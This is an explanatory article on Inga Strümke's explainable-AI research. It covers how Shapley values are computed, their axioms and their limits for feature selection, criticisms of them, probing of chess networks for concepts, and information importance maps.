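# Inga Strümke's research on explainable AI: Shapley values, concept detection and the limits of explanations

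## Strümke's research and how a Shapley value is computed

Inga Strümke is a Norwegian physicist and machine-learning researcher who works on explainable AI, which develops methods to make a trained model's outputs or inner workings understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to data by a computer, that takes in measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction. Fitting may adjust millions of numbers inside the model, so even a developer who can inspect every one often cannot tell why one patient gets a high risk score and another a low one. Strümke and her co-authors have worked on several ways of finding out why, and on testing whether the resulting explanations are any good.

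Strümke grew up in Narvik and took a master's degree in theoretical physics at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, according to her publisher's biography, SAP Press' *Inga Strümke*. She then took a doctorate at the University of Bergen. Her thesis, *Parameter Scans and Machine Learning for beyond Standard Model Physics* (2019), studies candidate theories beyond the Standard Model, the established theory of elementary particles, and uses machine learning where a signal is hard to pick out. One part uses a deep neural network to separate two kinds of Higgs boson with the same mass and very similar decays. Another uses a boosted decision tree (a model that adds up many small decision trees) to search for rare signal events in data that are mostly background. The thesis also discusses how far a classifier's output can be read as a probability when the training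 data come from simulations.

After her doctorate, Strümke worked on trustworthy AI and algorithm auditing at the consultancy PwC, then divided her time between NTNU and Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, according to Norway Summit's speaker biography, *Inga Strümke*. She is now an associate professor at NTNU's Norwegian Open AI Lab (Rognsvåg, 2026). On 1 October 2026, the Norwegian employees' organisation Akademikerne awarded her its annual prize for making knowledge about AI accessible to the public, as Rognsvåg reported in *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen*.

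Most of Strümke's research is joint work, with different co-authors for each subject, according to the publication list on NTNU's *Inga Strumke* page. Strümke wrote about the theory of Shapley values with Daniel Fryer and Hien Nguyen, who were both at Australian universities at the time, and about chess-playing networks with Patrik Hammersborg. The medical papers cover electrocardiograms, bowel polyps and drug levels in kidney-transplant patients, among other subjects, and were written with a larger group that includes Andrea Storås, Steven Hicks and Michael Riegler. Strümke worked with Anastasios Lekkas and Vilde Gjærum on explaining the behaviour of robots and of an agent that docks a ship. Espen Ihlen and Lars Adde are co-authors on human movement, including the early detection of cerebral palsy, and the first authors on that work are Felix Tempel and Kimji Pellano, two former NTNU doctoral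 students.

### What there is to explain

People want explanations of models for different reasons. The explainable AI group at NTNU mentions the law first. It says that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be explainable, and that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a claim to an explanation of automated decisions based on their personal data. Domain experts need to check whether a model has learned what they know about their subject, and whether its predictions rely on anything discriminatory. Developers need to know which assumptions a model has learned before they can judge how well it will work in use. Someone who has been refused a bank loan needs to know what the decision was based on and what would change it.

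These needs lead to three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which features, or input variables, matter in the data. Suppose a medical data set records each patient's height in both centimetres and inches. The two features are equally informative about the illness, and one can establish this without training a model for later use. The second question is which features matter to a particular trained model. The answer may be quite different, since the model may use the centimetres and ignore the inches entirely. The third question is what the model represents internally. It may compute a quantity that tracks the patients' sex, even though sex is not one of its features, and that quantity may or may not affect the prediction.

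Strümke treats the data and the model separately when teaching. In lectures at the Geilo Winter School, Strümke (2021), in *Shapley*, first had students divide the dependence in a data set of Boston house prices among its features, with no machine-learning model to explain. The lectures then turned to a trained model and whether it captures the dependence in the data.

Feature attribution is the usual tool for the first two questions. This kind of explanation gives each feature a number for its share in a result, which may be a single prediction or a model's overall performance. In NTNU's example, a loan is refused primarily because of low income and partly because of a record of default. When the input is an image, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and a saliency map is the natural way to present the numbers. It is a picture that marks the parts of the input that an explanation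 method rates as important.

Researchers study what happens inside a neural network through its activations, the numbers that a layer computes for a given input. GradCAM, a common method for drawing saliency maps, weights the activations of a late layer by how strongly the score for a chosen class responds to them, and highlights the image regions where the weighted sum is large. These regions only give a location, so a map that highlights a zebra's flank doesn't show whether the network responds to the stripes, the animal's outline or the grass behind it. Concept-based explanations are meant to supply that information. A concept is a property that people can name and label in the inputs, such as "has stripes". Researchers test whether the network's activations contain information about it, as Strümke and Hammersborg have done for concepts in chess.

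Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would change the output. For example, a rejected loan application might have succeeded if the applicant had asked for a smaller loan and earned a certain amount more. Gjærum, Strümke, Lekkas and Timothy Miller have built such explanations for robotic systems.

The many explanation methods can disagree about the same model, and NTNU acknowledges that explanations are sometimes inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from this problem, because it is the only way to divide credit among features that meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

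### Sharing a taxi

The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, give the definitions with features in place of players.

Let F be the set of all d features. The characteristic function C is a rule that gives a value C(S) to every set S of features drawn from F, with C = 0 for the empty set. C(S) could be, for instance, how much better than guessing a model predicts when it has only the features in S. The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S that does not yet contain it is the amount by which the value rises when i joins:

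C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S)

But this amount depends on S. A feature may add a lot to an empty model but nothing to one that already contains a near-copy of it. Shapley's solution is to add the features one at a time, record how much each contributes, and average each feature's contributions over every possible order.

A taxi ride makes a good example, and both the paper and the lectures use it. Three passengers live along one road, at 3, 7 and 10 kilometres from the start, and the fare is one krone per kilometre. The cab has to go as far as its furthest passenger, so C(S) is 10 if passenger 3 is in the car, 7 if passenger 2 is the furthest rider, and 3 if passenger 1 rides alone. Three passengers can join in six orders:

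| Order of joining | Passenger 1 adds | Passenger 2 adds | Passenger 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Each row adds up to 10, the full fare, and so do the averages. Passenger 1 pays 1 krone, passenger 2 pays 3 and passenger 3 pays 6.

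Going through all the orders is wasteful, because a marginal contribution depends only on who is already in the car and not on how they got there. The usual formula therefore groups the orders by the set S that precedes feature i:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S) )

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the features after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways, out of d! orders in total. With three passengers, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. Passenger 2 adds 7 to the empty car, 4 to a car carrying only passenger 1, and nothing once passenger 3 is aboard, so passenger 2's Shapley value is 7/3 + 4/6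 = 3, as in the table.

All the sets of a given size share a total weight of 1/d, however many of them there are. With ten features, the empty set has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 sets of four has a weight of 1/1260. What a feature adds to the empty set, or to the set of all the other features, therefore counts for far more than what it adds to any one set of intermediate size.

### The axioms

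Fryer and colleagues give four conditions, or axioms, that the Shapley value satisfies. Efficiency means that the shares add up to C(F), the value of the full set. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set. Symmetry gives equal shares to two features that always add the same amount as each other. Additivity means that if one characteristic function is the sum of two others, each feature's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two. Strümke's lectures illustrate additivity with a random forest, a model whose prediction is the average of many decision trees. A feature's Shapley value for the whole forest is the average of its values in the individual trees.

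(The preprint of the paper misprints the null-player condition as C(S ∪ {i}) = C({i}). It should read C(S ∪ {i}) = C(S). The slip matters, because passenger 3 meets the misprinted condition: any car with passenger 3 in it costs 10, the same as passenger 3 riding alone. The passenger who owes the most would then owe nothing.)

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing C(F) that satisfies all four conditions. In the taxi example, the road can be split into three stretches, each treated as a separate game. The first 3 kilometres cost 3 kroner whoever is in the car, so the passengers are interchangeable there, and by symmetry and efficiency each pays 1. The next 4 kilometres cost 4 kroner if passenger 2 or 3 is in the car. Passenger 1 is a null player on that stretch and pays nothing, while the other two pay 2 each. Only passenger 3 needs the last 3 kilometres, and so pays all 3 kroner. By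 additivity, the totals are 1, 1 + 2 = 3, and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The axioms alone determine these shares, without any averaging over orders. The general proof works the same way, because any characteristic function can be broken into simple pieces in which some players are interchangeable and the rest are null players.

A single condition, balanced contributions, can replace the last three axioms. It requires that, for every pair of players, removing either one changes the other's share by the same amount. If passenger 3 stays at home, passenger 2's share rises by 2.50 kroner, from 3 to 5.50. If passenger 2 stays at home, passenger 3's share also rises by 2.50 kroner, from 6 to 8.50.

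The axioms determine a unique division only once someone has chosen C. If the taxi company charged a flat 10 kroner for any trip, the same axioms would give each passenger a third of the fare, and that division would also be unique. Fryer and colleagues stress this point because they had seen what they considered too much reliance on the axioms as a guarantee, both in universities and in industry, especially among people who use Shapley values to decide which features a model should keep. Strümke told the students at Geilo that the characteristic function is "where the action is".

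### From taxis to predictions

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a widely used method that applies Shapley values to a model's individual predictions. C(S) is then the model's average output when the features in S keep the values they have in the case at hand and the other features vary, minus the average output over all cases. Take an invented loan model with two features. On average it gives applicants a 70% chance of approval, and it gives one particular applicant 30%. Knowing only this applicant's income lowers the average output by 25 points, knowing only the record of default lowers it by 10, and knowing both lowers it by 40. Income takes off 25 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −27.5. The default record takes off 10 or 15 and gets −12.5. Together they account for the whole 40-point gap between this applicant and the average, as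 efficiency requires. (Fryer and colleagues define C as never negative, but the formula works without that restriction.)

The phrase "the other features vary" can mean that their values vary independently of the known features or depend on them. The choice between these meanings can lead to different Shapley values for the same model and applicant.

The other practical difficulty is the amount of computation. The formula needs C(S) for every possible set of features, and each new feature doubles the number of sets. Three features make 8 sets, twenty make about a million and thirty make more than a billion. Even a single C(S) can be slow to compute, since it may require fitting a new model on the features in S or running an existing one on thousands of altered inputs. In most applications, the software therefore only estimates the Shapley value. One simple method draws some orders at random,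 records what each feature adds when it joins, and averages the results. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so one more correct decimal place takes about a hundred times as much computing. Some kinds of model allow shortcuts. For decision trees, a variant of SHAP uses the branching structure to compute its values exactly without visiting every set.

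## Choosing what a Shapley value measures, and when not to use it

The meaning of a Shapley value depends on its characteristic function. Fryer and colleagues use the term "game formulation" for two choices, the characteristic function C and what it means for a feature to be absent. The formulation determines whether a Shapley value describes the data or a trained model, and whether it helps with feature selection (choosing which features a model should keep).

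### Explaining data without a model

Statisticians applied Shapley values to linear regression before machine-learning researchers took them up. They used R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a linear formula accounts for, as the characteristic function. But R² misses nonlinear relationships. *Model independent feature attributions* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) gives the example of an outcome that is a weighted sum of squared features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The features determine the outcome completely, yet R² for one of the stronger features was about 0.004, because the outcome rises equally on both sides of zero and the best straight line is therefore flat.

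They therefore replaced R² with measures that respond to dependence of any shape, and called the resulting Shapley values Sunnies, for "Shapley values that uncover non-linear dependencies". Their main measure, the distance correlation, uses the distances between every pair of cases, first in the outcome and then in the features. It centres both sets of distances and measures whether they rise and fall together. Given unlimited data, the result is zero only if the features and the outcome are statistically independent. C(S) is the distance correlation between the outcome and the features in S, and calculating it involves no model.

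The exclusive-or function, XOR, shows why it helps to consider sets of features. Two features are coin flips worth 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Either feature alone gives no information about the outcome, while the two together determine it. Several methods gave these scores on 10,000 simulated cases:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation of each feature alone | 0 | 0 |
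| XGBoost model fitted on each feature alone | 0 | 0 |
| XGBoost's built-in importance score | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Sunnies | 0.265 | 0.265 |

The distance correlation for the pair is 0.53. Each feature adds nothing if it comes first and 0.53 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.265. XGBoost, a popular program for fitting boosted decision trees, has a built-in score that credits each feature with the improvement at the splits that use it. A tree for XOR improves only at its second split, so whichever feature is used there gets all the credit. SHAP divides the credit evenly, as Sunnies do, but it needs a trained model.

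Sunnies can also help to check a model, because one can compute them for the model's output instead of the outcome. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen compare three sets of Shapley values, which measure how much the labels (the recorded outcomes), the model's predictions and the residuals (the labels minus the predictions) each depend on the features. If the model has captured the data well, the predictions should depend on each feature about as much as the labels do, and the residuals should depend on none of them.

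The researchers tested this on simulated data with Y = X1 + X2 + 5·X3·X4·X5 plus a little noise, where X4 and X5 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. X3 therefore affects Y only when X4 and X5 are both 1. A linear model cannot represent this interaction. Its best fit ignores X4 and X5 and gives X3 a constant slope of 1.25, because the true slope is 5 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values showed that the predictions depended more on X3 than the labels did, and less on X4 and X5, with no significant difference for X1 and X2. The residuals depended on X3, X4 and X5. When the researchers added the product X3·X4·X5 to the model, these discrepancies disappeared. The method identified the features that the model handled badly, but an analyst who did not already know the formula would still have had to work out what was missing.

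Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen tested the approach on real data from a US health survey that followed 14,407 adults between 1971 and 1992. They trained an XGBoost model to predict the risk of death and examined three of its 16 features. The predictions depended more on age than the recorded survival times did. Among women, the predictions depended less on systolic blood pressure than the survival times did, which suggests that the model represented blood pressure less well for women than for men. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept and note that none of them is a medical expert.

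### Why a high share is not a reason to keep a feature

The simplest way to select features with Shapley values is to compute a value for every feature and keep the k features with the highest values. Fryer and colleagues found several papers that proposed or applied a version of this procedure, and set out to show that the axioms do not justify it.

Their first counterexample reuses the taxi ride, with C(S) now the performance of a model with the features in S. Feature 3 alone achieves the maximum of 10, so features 1 and 2 add nothing. They still receive shares of 1 and 3, because they would be useful in models that lack feature 3. This failure is mild because feature 3 still ranks first, but it would mislead someone who kept every feature with a share above zero.

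In their "secret holder" game, the ranking itself is wrong. Player 1 is worth nothing alone, while players 2 and 3 are worth 7 each alone and 7 together. But player 1 has a secret that raises any team they join to the maximum of 10. Player 1 adds 0 when joining first and 3 in any other position, for a Shapley value of 2. Players 2 and 3 get 4 each, largely because of what they are worth alone. Keeping the two highest-ranked players therefore gives a team worth 7, while pairing either of them with player 1 gives a team worth 10.

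Anyone who has calculated the Shapley values exactly already knows C(S) for every set and can look up the best one. The symmetry axiom is also a problem because it gives two nearly identical features nearly equal shares, so selecting features by rank may keep both even though one is redundant.

Fryer and colleagues then simulated data in which the right choice is known. The first simulation follows an example by Ma and Tourani. The outcome Y is the sum of three independent features, X1, X2 and X3, plus noise. A fourth feature, Z, is the same sum plus separate noise. The three features and both noise terms each have a variance of 4. Z adds no information about Y once a model has X1, X2 and X3, so these three features are the Markov boundary of Y, the smallest set that makes all the other features superfluous.

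With R² as the characteristic function, however, Z gets a Shapley value of 0.26 and the others get 0.16 each. SHAP gave the same order for an XGBoost model fitted to a million cases, where the average size of the SHAP values was 1.4 for Z and 1.1 for each of the others. Anyone who kept the top three features would keep Z and drop one of the features that make up Y.

That mistake lowers R² from 0.75 to 0.625. The variance of Y is 4 × 4 = 16, and X1, X2 and X3 together account for 12 of it, so R² = 12/16 = 0.75. If the model uses Z, X1 and X2 instead, X1 and X2 account for 8. Subtracting them from Z leaves X3 plus noise of the same variance, which is enough to recover half the variance of X3, or 2, so R² = (8 + 2)/16 = 0.625.

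Z ranks first by the same arithmetic. It adds 0.56 to the empty set, 0.33 to a set with one of the other features, 0.125 to a set with two, and nothing to a set with all three. The average of these four numbers is 0.26. Z's rank comes entirely from small sets that someone able to use three features would not choose.

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) did better in this simulation, giving Z a score of 1 and the others 4 each. Its characteristic function is the amount by which a model's expected loss (its average error on some chosen scale) falls when the model has the features in S. SAGE therefore scores a feature by how much it helps the model predict correctly over a whole data set, whereas SHAP explains single predictions whether or not they are correct.

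SAGE also succeeded in a second simulation, where X1 influences Y only through two yes-or-no features, X2 and X3. These two are informative together but almost useless separately. SHAP again ranked the superfluous feature, X1, first, with a value of 1.43 against 0.50 and 0.40 for the other two, while SAGE gave X1 almost nothing.

In a simulation of the secret-holder game, X1 has no effect of its own but multiplies the effects of X2 and X3. Both SAGE (4.6, 5.8 and 5.9) and SHAP (0.97, 1.52 and 1.48) scored X1 lowest, although the two best pairs of features both contain it. The researchers tried 6,561 combinations of effect sizes, and ordinary Shapley values made this mistake only where the multiplying effect was slightly stronger than the separate effects.

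Fryer and colleagues conclude that presenting abstract axioms as "favourable and fair" invites "magical thinking" in explainable AI. Their counterexamples are enough to refute a general guarantee, but they do not show how often the ranking fails on real data, and Fryer and colleagues call for extensive empirical studies of that question. The counterexamples also do not count against using Shapley values to describe how credit is distributed among a model's features when someone intends to keep all of them.

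### What it means for a feature to be absent

SAGE's success with Z may have more to do with how absent features are treated than with the loss. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines SAGE by conditional sampling, in which absent features take values that are typical given the known ones. Under this definition, SAGE would make the same mistake as R² if the model predicted Y as well as possible and the loss were the squared error. C(S) would then be R² multiplied by the variance of Y, so Z would score 16 × 0.255 = 4.1 and the others 2.6 each.

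Marginal sampling draws values for the absent features independently of the known ones. The ideal model predicts X1 + X2 + X3 and never uses Z, so under marginal sampling Z scores 0 and the other features score 4 each, close to what Fryer and colleagues reported. Covert, Lundberg and Lee say that marginal sampling makes SAGE reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less. In the Z example, this is enough to correct the ranking.

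*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) also compares ways of handling absent features. It explains a neural network that had learned by trial and error to move a lever to a target angle with a robot arm. The network's inputs include the arm's joint angles and the distances from the gripper to the lever. The joint angles determine where the gripper is, but KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP with marginal sampling, treats the two kinds of input as independent. Causal SHAP takes a rough ordering of causes and effects from the user, so fixing a joint angle also changes the likely distances, and the angle gets credit for this indirect effect. At the three moments the researchers examined, causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles and KernelSHAP gave more to the distances. They consider the causal version closer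 to human intuition because the network controls the joints, but they did not test this on users. They also found it curious that causal SHAP gave the lever's angle the least credit when the gripper was grasping the lever.

Any Shapley value computed from a sample is an estimate. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) derives confidence intervals for shares of R² and applies them to house prices in Melbourne. For houses more than 25 kilometres from the centre, the share attributed to distance from the centre rose from 0.03 in early 2019 to 0.10 a year later, and the intervals did not overlap, although the total R² was 0.37 in both years.

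Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties with application to large genotype data*, for a variant of SAGE that takes less computation. In their simulation, a pure-noise feature came seventh out of 100 in a ranking based on SHAP. Its interval on fresh data included zero, correctly suggesting that it might not matter, but the intervals of two features with weak real effects also included zero. Such intervals cover the error from limited data but not the error from a badly chosen C.

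### Critics and repairs

In *Feature Importance*, the statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) go further than Strümke and her co-authors. They ask why anyone should care how a feature performs in all possible submodels, when most of them predict badly. They also see no reason for feature importances to add up when features interact, and they find the resulting values hard to interpret. They prefer LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), which measures how much the prediction error grows when one feature is left out of the full model.

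LOCO does well on the examples above. Only feature 3 scores above zero in the taxi game, and only player 1 does in the secret-holder game. With R² as the measure of performance, Z scores 0 and X1, X2 and X3 score 0.125 each. But if a data set has height in both centimetres and inches, both features score zero, because dropping either one doesn't reduce performance. Someone who dropped both on that basis could lose important information.

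Shapley values split the credit for height equally between the two columns. Verdinelli and Wasserman object to this too, because a feature can then receive credit even if the outcome depends on it only through its copy. The equal split reasonably describes the data, but not a formula that uses only one of the columns, so whether the objection holds depends on which of the two we want to explain.

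They looked for measures that correlation between features does not distort, and found that these have to rely on the model's behaviour in regions with hardly any data. They recommend a version of LOCO that adjusts for how well the other features predict the one in question. They do not recommend Shapley values "for general use", though they allow for exceptions such as computer experiments, where the user controls how the inputs vary. They also suggest changing the Shapley weights to favour submodels that predict well and whose features are nearly independent of the feature of interest, but their two examples are only a proof of concept.

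The harshest criticism comes from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features sufficient if its values guarantee the model's prediction whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed without making it insufficient. One of their examples has three features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the model copies feature 2, and otherwise it copies feature 3. For the input (1, 0, 1), the model returns 0. Features 1 and 2 guarantee this result, and feature 3 is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still 1/8, because learning that feature 3 is 1 raises the model's average output when feature 1 is unknown.

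Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 62%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Across all functions, these reversals occurred for about 10% of inputs. In six classifiers trained on small benchmark data sets, the proportion ranged from 3% to 59%.

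In a follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva proved that functions with these defects exist for any number of features above a small minimum. The defects are therefore not limited to tiny examples, but the proof does not show how common they are in practice. Both papers also assume that all inputs are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

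These results show a defect in the game formulation where C(S) is the model's average output. The defect disappears if C(S) is instead 1 when the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 when they are not. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its Shapley value is always zero. In the example with the input (1, 0, 1), features 1 and 2 each get 1/2 and feature 3 gets 0.

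This repair is hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed exactly and quickly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. They propose ranking features by how often each appears in minimal sufficient sets, with more weight on smaller sets, but the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

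## Finding chess concepts inside a trained network

Shapley values divide credit among a model's inputs, but they don't show what a neural network computes between input and output. Strümke and Hammersborg, who was a student at NTNU when their work began, have studied this computation through chess. Players have named the game's concepts over centuries, and a short program can detect many of them, such as whether a player is in check or can capture the opponent's queen. Researchers can therefore label as many positions as they like without asking an expert.

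### How concept detection works

Been Kim and colleagues introduced the basic idea for image classifiers in 2018. As *FastCAV* (2025) describes it, the user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then feeds both sets to the network and fits a linear classifier to distinguish them using the activations of a single layer. If the classifier does well, that layer's activations contain information about stripes.

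*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to chess. AlphaZero is a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result. The program uses both to search through possible continuations. The network saw no human games in training, so any human concept in its activations must have arisen from self-play.

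Suppose the concept is "the player to move is in check". The researchers write a function f(s) that returns 1 if this is true of position s and 0 if it is not, and collect equal numbers of positions of each kind. They run every position through the network and record L(s), the activations after one layer. On most of the positions they then fit a probe, a small logistic classifier, by choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimise

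mean of (σ(w · L(s) + b) − f(s))² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

The function σ turns the weighted sum of activations into a number between 0 and 1, and the first term measures how far that number is from the correct label. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a few activations. Without this penalty, the probe could fit chance patterns in the training positions, because each layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations. The researchers then test the probe on positions they held back. They repeat this for every layer and for a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different stages of training.

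The score is 2 × accuracy − 1. A probe that classifies 90% of the held-back positions correctly scores 0.8, and one that guesses scores 0. Equal numbers of positive and negative positions are essential, because checks are rare in ordinary play and a probe that always answered "no" would otherwise look accurate.

As a control, researchers fit probes to random labels and expect a score of about 0. No probe can predict random labels for positions outside its training set, so a higher score would point to a mistake, such as the same position appearing in both the training and test sets. This control cannot show whether the network or the probe computed the concept, so McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw input, which gives the pieces' locations directly. A layer can't add information about the position beyond what is in the input, but it can make some of that information easier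 for a probe to read. Comparing a probe fitted to the layer with one fitted to the input shows how much easier.

McGrath and colleagues tested 116 concepts of their own and many more from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written formula for evaluating positions. Many concepts became much easier to read after about 32,000 of the million training steps. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, a numerical score, the probes reached an R² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on after 64,000 training steps. A second training run gave very similar results. Some concepts, including the threats in a position, were easiest to read in an early layer and faded later. The network may discard such intermediate results after using them, or encode them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

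McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. The estimate was too favourable to White in 12 of them, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out a capture in the middle of an exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the capture.

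### Small boards and an open network

Other researchers could not reproduce these results, because AlphaZero's network is not public. Training a substitute was also beyond most research groups, since AlphaZero had played an estimated 44 million games against itself. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) instead trained networks on smaller boards, one on a 4×5 board with 25,000 games of self-play and another on a 6×6 board with 200,000. The 4×5 game is small enough to search completely, and the search showed that perfect play leads to a draw. The 4×5 network drew almost all its games by the end of training.

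No archive of human games exists for such boards, so Hammersborg and Strümke had the checkpoints play each other, with some random moves for variety, and sampled positions from those games. Each of four concepts got 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions, a fifth of which they kept for testing. Probes for random labels scored about 0 in every layer. (The paper's score formula lacks the absolute-value bars that turn differences into errors. Taken literally, it gives a perfect probe a score of −1.)

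*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2024; preprint 2023) moved on to full-size chess. It uses Leela Chess Zero, an open project that trains networks in AlphaZero's style on games generated by volunteers' computers. The project publishes its finished networks and training checkpoints, including a family with AlphaZero's architecture. Hammersborg and Strümke took 12 checkpoints of a network with 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose input is added back to their output. They probed every block at each checkpoint for eight concepts and a random control, giving 2,160 scores.

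The concepts appeared in a different order in each network:

| Network | Readable first | Readable later |
|---|---|---|
| 4×5 board | More pieces than the opponent | Threat to the opponent's queen (about 30 rounds of training), then available checkmate (about 50); check stays weak |
| 6×6 board | More pieces than the opponent and available checkmate, both from the start | Threat to the opponent's queen; check, which keeps improving |
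| Leela, 8×8 board | Check | Threats to either side's queen |

Hammersborg and Strümke have a plausible explanation for the concepts the network learns early on the 4×5 board. At the start of training it moves almost at random, and in such play the side with more pieces is more likely to win, so material advantage is the most useful concept to detect. The queen controls more squares than any other piece, so a threat to the opponent's queen is the next most useful.

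On the 6×6 board, two concepts could be detected before the network had learned anything. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its residual connections, which carry the input forward largely intact. A high score is therefore evidence of learning only if it exceeds the untrained network's score. On the 4×5 board, the score for check remained low even though the network played about as well as possible. They had expected check to matter because it severely restricts the legal moves, and they suggest that the proportion of legal moves on such a small board explains the result.

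Hammersborg and Strümke report a "striking similarity" between Leela's results and AlphaZero's. They also found that pawn concepts, such as having two pawns on the same file, were easier to detect in earlier blocks. The comparison with AlphaZero is based on how the plots look, because the two sets of checkpoints do not correspond one to one. Getting similar results from a public network is still important because anyone can now check them or try other methods on it. The article is the latest study of concepts on NTNU's list of Strümke's publications, where the research papers from 2025 deal with movement data.

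### Hiding pieces from the network

Concept detection only covers concepts that someone has labelled. A chess player may instead want to know which pieces the network's choice of move depended on. SHAP and similar methods would test this by removing pieces and recording how the output changes. Hammersborg and Strümke argue that this works badly in chess, where boards that look alike can be very different positions. In one of their examples, moving a single black pawn turns a harmless group of pieces into a threat of mate in one. Removing a piece can likewise open a line or end a defence on the other side of the board, and the change in output then reflects the new position as much as the piece's importance in the old one.

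In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) nonetheless removes pieces, pointing out that chess analysts have long done so in their heads even though the rules do not allow it. This gives each piece a score for its contribution to the evaluation of a position, which can be useful for teaching. But the kings get no score, because a position without a king is invalid, and the calculation takes a lot of computation when most of the other 30 pieces are still on the board.

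Hammersborg and Strümke's alternative is the information importance map, or II-map. They put a second network, the masking network, in front of the one that chooses moves. The input is 12 grids of 8×8 squares, one for each type and colour of piece, and the masking network gives each of the 768 entries a probability. During training, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every entry and erases the entry if the number exceeds its probability. The move network receives only the remaining entries. The II-map shows these probabilities on the board. A piece with a value near 1 almost always reaches the move network, and one with a value near 0 almost never does.

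Hammersborg and Strümke train both networks together to choose good moves while keeping the sum of the probabilities small. The второй goal penalizes everything the masking network lets through, so showing a piece is worthwhile only if it improves the moves enough. A stronger penalty hides more of the board but usually reduces accuracy. Erasing is all-or-nothing, so it provides no usable gradient for the usual training procedure, and they substitute an approximate one.

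Hammersborg and Strümke cite an estimate that training a strong chess network from played moves takes about 12 million games. They used about two million by training their new pair of networks to imitate an existing strong model. That model gave a probability to every legal move in each position, and the pair learned to reproduce those probabilities from the masked board. This gives more information per position than the one move that was played. They mention in the preprint that many combinations of the two networks were still very unstable until they made the masking network smaller and slowed the learning down.

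### What the II-map guarantees

The article says the method is guaranteed to highlight "exhaustively and exclusively" the information the model uses. The guarantee is narrower than this wording suggests, but its basis is sound. If the mask erases a piece, the move network does not receive that piece's entry, whereas a GradCAM map can leave a piece unmarked even though the network responds to it.

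The explanation applies to the new move network together with its mask. The strong teacher model still receives every piece and may compute the same move differently. The mask also covers only the pieces, so other inputs, such as whose turn it is, are never hidden. The penalty makes the masking network less likely to show useless pieces but doesn't rule it out.

An erased piece can also continue to influence the move, so the map can understate its importance. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the map gave low importance to the king that had to be mated. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the king stood where it usually stands in such positions, so the move network could infer its location from the pieces around it. When they moved the king to a less likely square, its importance rose sharply.

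The masking network could also pass on information about the pieces it hides, because it receives the whole board and can use the hidden pieces to decide which others to show. It could, for instance, show a certain pawn only when the enemy king is in the corner, and the move network could learn to infer the king's position from that pawn. Hammersborg and Strümke do not report such a code, but they concede that the method seems to produce "somewhat adversarial representations" and that the penalty may obscure information more than remove it. They argue that ordinary networks probably have such representations too, and that the II-map at least makes them visible.

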